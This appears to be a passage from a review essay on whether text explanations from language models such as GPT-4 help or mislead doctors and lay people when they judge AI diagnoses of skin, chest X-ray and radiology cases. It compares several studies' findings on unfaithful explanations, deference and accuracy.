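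In the other arrangement, the language model makes the diagnosis itself and gives its own reasons. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues tested this on radiologists in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026). They gave GPT-4 a short case description with one or two scans and asked it for a diagnosis.

### Why readable reasons may be unfaithful

When GPT-4V justifies another model's diagnosis, it receives the photograph and a word such as "melanoma", but no information about how the classifier reached that result. It would therefore give the same explanation, apart from random differences in wording, for any classifier that returned "melanoma" for the same photograph. If the classifier had reacted to a ruler beside the mole, a heatmap might highlight the ruler, but GPT-4V would probably still write about the mole's border and colours, because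 these are the usual grounds for suspecting melanoma.

Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) linked the text more closely to the diagnosis in *Fool Me Once?*. The classifier and the explanation generator in their chest X-ray model use the same image features, so the researchers call the model self-explaining. But the generator also receives the classifier's prediction, and nothing forces it to describe the features that produced that prediction.

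A language model's reasons for its own diagnosis can be post-hoc too, because the model can write the diagnosis first. Spitzer and colleagues print one of GPT-4's step-by-step answers, about a woman with a mass in the socket of a blind eye and many more in her liver. The answer opens with the diagnosis, a melanoma of the eye that has spread, and then lists six points in support, so the written points cannot have led to the diagnosis. One point is headed "Pathological Confirmation", but the case description includes no laboratory result, only the fact that surgeons removed the eye to relieve symptoms and obtain tissue.

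If a model writes its reasons before its diagnosis, they can influence the diagnosis because they become part of the text from which the model predicts it. However, the model still has the whole case as input, so its diagnosis may depend on details that the reasons omit. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* found that fewer than a fifth of the symptom concepts that language models cited had driven their answers.

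Spitzer and colleagues acknowledge that unfaithful explanations do little to help users check a model's reasoning. But if an explanation mentions masses in the liver, a radiologist can still look for them on the scan, whatever led the model to its answer.

This does not help against a consistent flaw in the model, such as the age bias that the heatmaps in the respiratory-failure experiment hinted at. A language model asked to justify the biased predictions would presumably have described shadows in the lungs, leaving readers with no hint of the bias.

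### Text and heatmaps on chest X-rays

In the earliest of the three experiments, Kayser and colleagues recruited 85 doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. For each X-ray, an AI suggested one finding, such as pneumonia, and participants judged whether it was definitely present, maybe present or not present. Each participant saw 20 X-rays with no explanation, 20 with a Grad-CAM heatmap, 20 with a text explanation and 20 with both. The AI's suggestion was right for 70% of the X-rays.

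Across all the images, participants were about equally accurate in the four conditions. But when the AI was wrong, they were 7.3 percentage points less accurate with text alone than with text and a heatmap, and 6.2 points less accurate than with a heatmap alone. They nevertheless ranked the text-only version first on average and the heatmap-only version last. They also thought the AI with heatmaps was 17% less accurate than the AI with text, although the same classifier made all the suggestions.

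Three radiologists rated how much of each explanation was clinically correct. A highly rated explanation can still support a wrong diagnosis, for example by describing a real shadow but attributing it to the wrong disease. When the AI was wrong but the text was comparatively correct, participants were 10.1 points more likely to agree with the AI than they were without an explanation. Making the text more accurate would therefore not remove the risk of misleading doctors.

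Text with a heatmap worked best when a correct explanation accompanied a right suggestion or a poor explanation accompanied a wrong one. Accuracy was then 6.3 points higher than without an explanation and 7.1 points higher than with text alone. When the quality of the explanation did not match that of the advice, the combination lowered accuracy by 3.9 points, which was just short of statistical significance.

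A doctor cannot tell in advance which of these situations applies, so the value of the combination depends on how often poor explanations accompany wrong advice. They often do, but Kayser and colleagues chose images so that the quality ratings would be evenly spread, and their mix of cases may not resemble a hospital's.

### Lay people judging moles

Xu and colleagues tested explanations on both doctors and people without medical training. After a short lesson on recognising melanoma, 623 lay people each judged whether 12 photographs showed a melanoma or a nevus (an ordinary mole). They saw a classifier's prediction and confidence, either alone or with a heatmap, similar photographs, or text written by GPT-4V. The classifier was right about 10 of the 12 photographs.

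The AI raised average accuracy from 69.7% to 75.8%, mostly because people recognised more of the harmless moles. The table shows how much each kind of support changed accuracy, in percentage points.

| What participants saw | AI right | AI wrong | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Prediction and heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Prediction and similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
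| Prediction and text | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Text explanations helped most when the AI was right and did the most harm when it was wrong. The extra harm compared with the prediction alone was statistically significant, though not by a wide margin (p = 0.035). Text also did better on average, but only because the classifier was right five times out of six. On these figures, text would do worse than the prediction alone if the AI were right less than about 58% of the time. Someone who photographs a mole at home cannot know whether the AI is that reliable for their skin and camera.

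These figures come from the preprint. *Nature Medicine* published the study on 4 August 2026, and Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports the same 13.4, 21.1 and 14.6 points from the published article. In *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from his department, Columbia DBMI, the lead author gives the first two as about 13% and 21%. Neither report includes the 8.6 points for the prediction alone, so its only source here is the preprint.

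GPT-4V rarely invented signs of disease, but more often cited standard criteria that the photograph met only partly or unclearly. In one case, the classifier mistook a dysplastic nevus, a mole with an unusual appearance, for a melanoma. GPT-4V wrote that the two halves of the mole did not match in shape. Such moles are often lopsided, so a lay reader who checked the photograph could easily have thought it confirmed the diagnosis.

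Participants also followed the text when it was poor. GPT-4V generated each explanation once, without selection or refinement, although Digital Health Insights describes some of them as intentionally low quality. Three dermatologists rated the explanations for correctness and informativeness. When the AI was right but the explanation was low quality, text still had an advantage of about 12 points over heatmaps. When the AI was wrong, text weakened the link between how confident participants were and whether they were right.

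Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their instructions to GPT-4V may have encouraged a confident tone. Explanations that mentioned doubts might mislead fewer people, but the researchers did not test any.

### Primary care physicians and medical students

The 153 primary care physicians had a much harder task. They saw a photograph with no patient history and typed in their three most likely diagnoses. Their only list of options was an auto-complete function covering 445 skin diseases. The AI was right in about 79% of cases. Without it, the physicians' first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time. Using the AI raised this by 21.5 percentage points.

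Physicians gained the most from the prediction alone (25.8 points) and the least from text (17.7 points). Digital Health Insights gives the same figures. Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reports that clinicians performed best with only a prediction. That is true of the averages, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.27), so the experiment doesn't establish that text held the physicians back.

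When the AI was wrong, the physicians' accuracy barely changed with any kind of explanation. Xu and colleagues conclude that physicians are resilient to wrong advice, and Columbia DBMI calls their expertise a firewall. The evidence for this is weaker than it sounds, because the physicians were right only 11.5% of the time and so had little accuracy to lose. Each physician saw wrong advice on about 2.5 images. If half the physicians decided before seeing the advice, and did as well on these images as on the others, they had about 22 correct answers in total that the AI could have led them to change, or only five or six for each kind of explanation.

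The measure also does not capture some of the harm. If a physician replaces a wrong diagnosis with a different wrong one from the AI, accuracy stays the same even though the physician has followed bad advice. The patient may be worse off if the AI's diagnosis leads to a more harmful treatment or a longer delay.

A comparison with 320 medical students is better evidence that experience protects doctors, because the students did the same task. The share who were right only when the AI was right was 6.7 percentage points higher among students than among physicians, but the plausible range is 0.4 to 13 points.

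Text explanations may have helped the physicians judge when their diagnoses were likely to be right. The correlation between their confidence and their accuracy was 0.49 with text and 0.08 without AI. A doctor who knows which diagnoses are doubtful could send those patients to a dermatologist.

### Seeing the advice first

Xu and colleagues randomly assigned participants to decide before or after they saw the AI's advice. Those who saw it first reviewed each answer afterward with the advice hidden. Final accuracy was about the same in both orders, for both lay people and physicians.

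The researchers still recommend that clinicians decide first, because seeing the advice first seemed to make people more deferential. They counted as deferential any participant who got no cases right when the AI was wrong. Among lay people, the deferential share was on average 8.4 percentage points higher when the advice came first, but the difference was not statistically significant for any kind of explanation. Among physicians, the largest increase was 19 points, with text explanations. That is three or four people, since each of the eight groups had about 19 physicians.

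This way of counting also does not separate deference from lack of skill. A physician who is right 11.5% of the time would get both of two hard images wrong about 78% of the time without any advice. The same problem affects the comparison with the students. It may also partly explain why deferential participants had been less accurate before they saw the AI's advice. Zewe quotes the lead author as saying that the people who could benefit most from AI are often the most likely to be led astray. This is plausible, but the definition of deference would produce some of that pattern by itself.

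Spitzer and colleagues cite research that supports the opposite order. Suggestions improved diagnosis when doctors received them before forming a hypothesis, but made little difference afterwards. These findings are compatible, since doctors who have not yet settled on a diagnosis are probably more open to suggestions, both good and bad. A hospital that makes its doctors decide first may therefore prevent some errors but also lose the benefit of some useful advice.

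### Step-by-step reasons for radiologists

The radiology experiment compared three ways for a language model to present its diagnosis. In late 2025, each of 101 US radiologists diagnosed 20 patients from a *New England Journal of Medicine* series, typing their answers freely. One group had no AI. The others received GPT-4's output as a single diagnosis with little or no reasoning, a list of five possible diagnoses with a short comment on each, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasons.

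| Format | GPT-4's diagnosis right | Radiologists' gain over no AI | Wrong advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 75% | 5.0 points (not significant) | 30.6% |
| List of five | 65% (first on the list) | 2.5 points (not significant) | 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasons | 80% | 12.2 points | 30.4% |

The last column covers cases in which both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong. For the list, it shows how often radiologists gave the list's first diagnosis.

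The 12.2-point gain includes both the effect of receiving advice and the effect of the step-by-step reasons. Radiologists given these reasons were 7.2 points more accurate than those given a single diagnosis, but part of that difference comes from better advice. GPT-4 diagnosed one more case out of 20 correctly when asked to explain step by step, which could account for up to five of the 7.2 points.

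To address this problem, Spitzer and colleagues first looked only at cases in which GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format, and found no significant advantage for the steps. Radiologists were right in 94% of these cases with steps, 96% with lists and 90% with a single diagnosis. But this comparison leaves out the cases in which the formats differed most. When the researchers kept all the cases and adjusted for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct, the steps still had an advantage. The steps probably help, but by less than the headline figure.

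It is less clear how step-by-step explanations help. Spitzer and colleagues think that visible reasoning lets radiologists judge whether to accept the advice. LMU München's press release, *Medizinische Diagnosen*, adds that brief answers can encourage misplaced trust. But radiologists followed wrong advice about as often when shown the steps as when shown a single diagnosis. They also accepted 94% of GPT-4's correct diagnoses when the steps contained errors, compared with 91% when the steps were correct. If radiologists had judged the diagnoses by the steps, they should have accepted fewer diagnoses with faulty steps, unless those cases happened to be easier. The steps may simply have made correct diagnoses more convincing.

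The result for lists is more surprising, because doctors compare diagnoses in their own work and often ask AI to do the same. GPT-4's first diagnosis was wrong in seven of the 20 cases, and in three of these the right diagnosis was second on the list. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options make a list look complete and discourage doctors from thinking of others. That would explain why radiologists missed diagnoses that were not on the list, but not why they passed over a correct second entry. GPT-4's comments on each diagnosis may have contributed. In the printed example, they describe the first diagnosis as the best fit and give reasons against each of the other four.

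### Why the results differ

The three experiments seem to disagree about whether text helps, partly because they differed in how accurate the AI was compared with its users. The skin classifier was right far more often than the physicians, and GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any group of radiologists. When the AI is more accurate than its users, anything that persuades them to follow it will raise their average accuracy. In the chest X-ray experiment, the AI was wrong for 30% of the images and the doctors had a reasonable chance of noticing, so persuasion brought no overall gain.

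The tasks also differed. Lay people and the chest X-ray readers had to accept or reject one suggestion, so anyone misled by wrong advice got the answer wrong. The primary care physicians could answer with any skin disease and were usually wrong even without bad advice, which would hide much of its effect. Their apparent resistance to bad advice may not carry over to a task they are good at, such as deciding whether a patient with a familiar rash needs a referral.

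Expertise probably still makes a difference. Xu and colleagues argue that physicians compare an explanation with what they already know, whereas lay people use it to form an opinion. The students' results fit this. But expertise did not protect the radiologists from the lists, even though they had nearly 14 years of medical experience on average.

How easily experts can check an explanation also matters, as it did with the annotated brain scans. Nearly all the findings in GPT-4's printed answer about the woman with the eye tumour come from the written case description, so a radiologist could confirm them in seconds. A statement that a mole is asymmetrical is harder to check, particularly for someone who doesn't know how much asymmetry is normal. A heatmap beside the text can show the reader where to look, which may be why the combination did better than text alone on the chest X-rays.

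*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* tested a system that gives reasons in text and marks the corresponding regions of the image. The system increased dermatologists' confidence and trust, but not necessarily their accuracy. But a 2025 eye-tracking study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, found that explanations raised dermatologists' balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) by 2.8 points compared with AI that gave none.

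Marking the region only lets a doctor confirm that a finding is there. The doctor also has to decide whether the finding supports this diagnosis rather than another, and in the chest X-ray experiment, people made mistakes even when the text described the image fairly well. None of the epilepsy, skin and radiology studies tested text designed to give the strongest evidence against the AI's own diagnosis.

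Both experiments also used language models from 2024 or earlier. Newer models are probably right more often, which would increase the average benefit of following their advice. If they also write more convincingly, their remaining errors could be harder to spot.

For patients, Xu and colleagues suggest showing how uncertain the AI is, or replacing text with similar photographs that people have to compare. Their results give little support for using photographs. When the AI was wrong, the photographs lowered lay people's accuracy by 17.0 points, more than the prediction alone did. The software had selected only photographs with the same diagnosis as the prediction, so people saw no examples of the other diagnosis. Showing photographs of both melanomas and harmless moles would allow a fairer comparison.

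In Columbia DBMI's article, the lead author also proposes that health AI for the public should help patients prepare for an appointment by listing what they have noticed, what remains uncertain and what to ask. Patients could use such a list without having to judge whether the AI's diagnosis is right.
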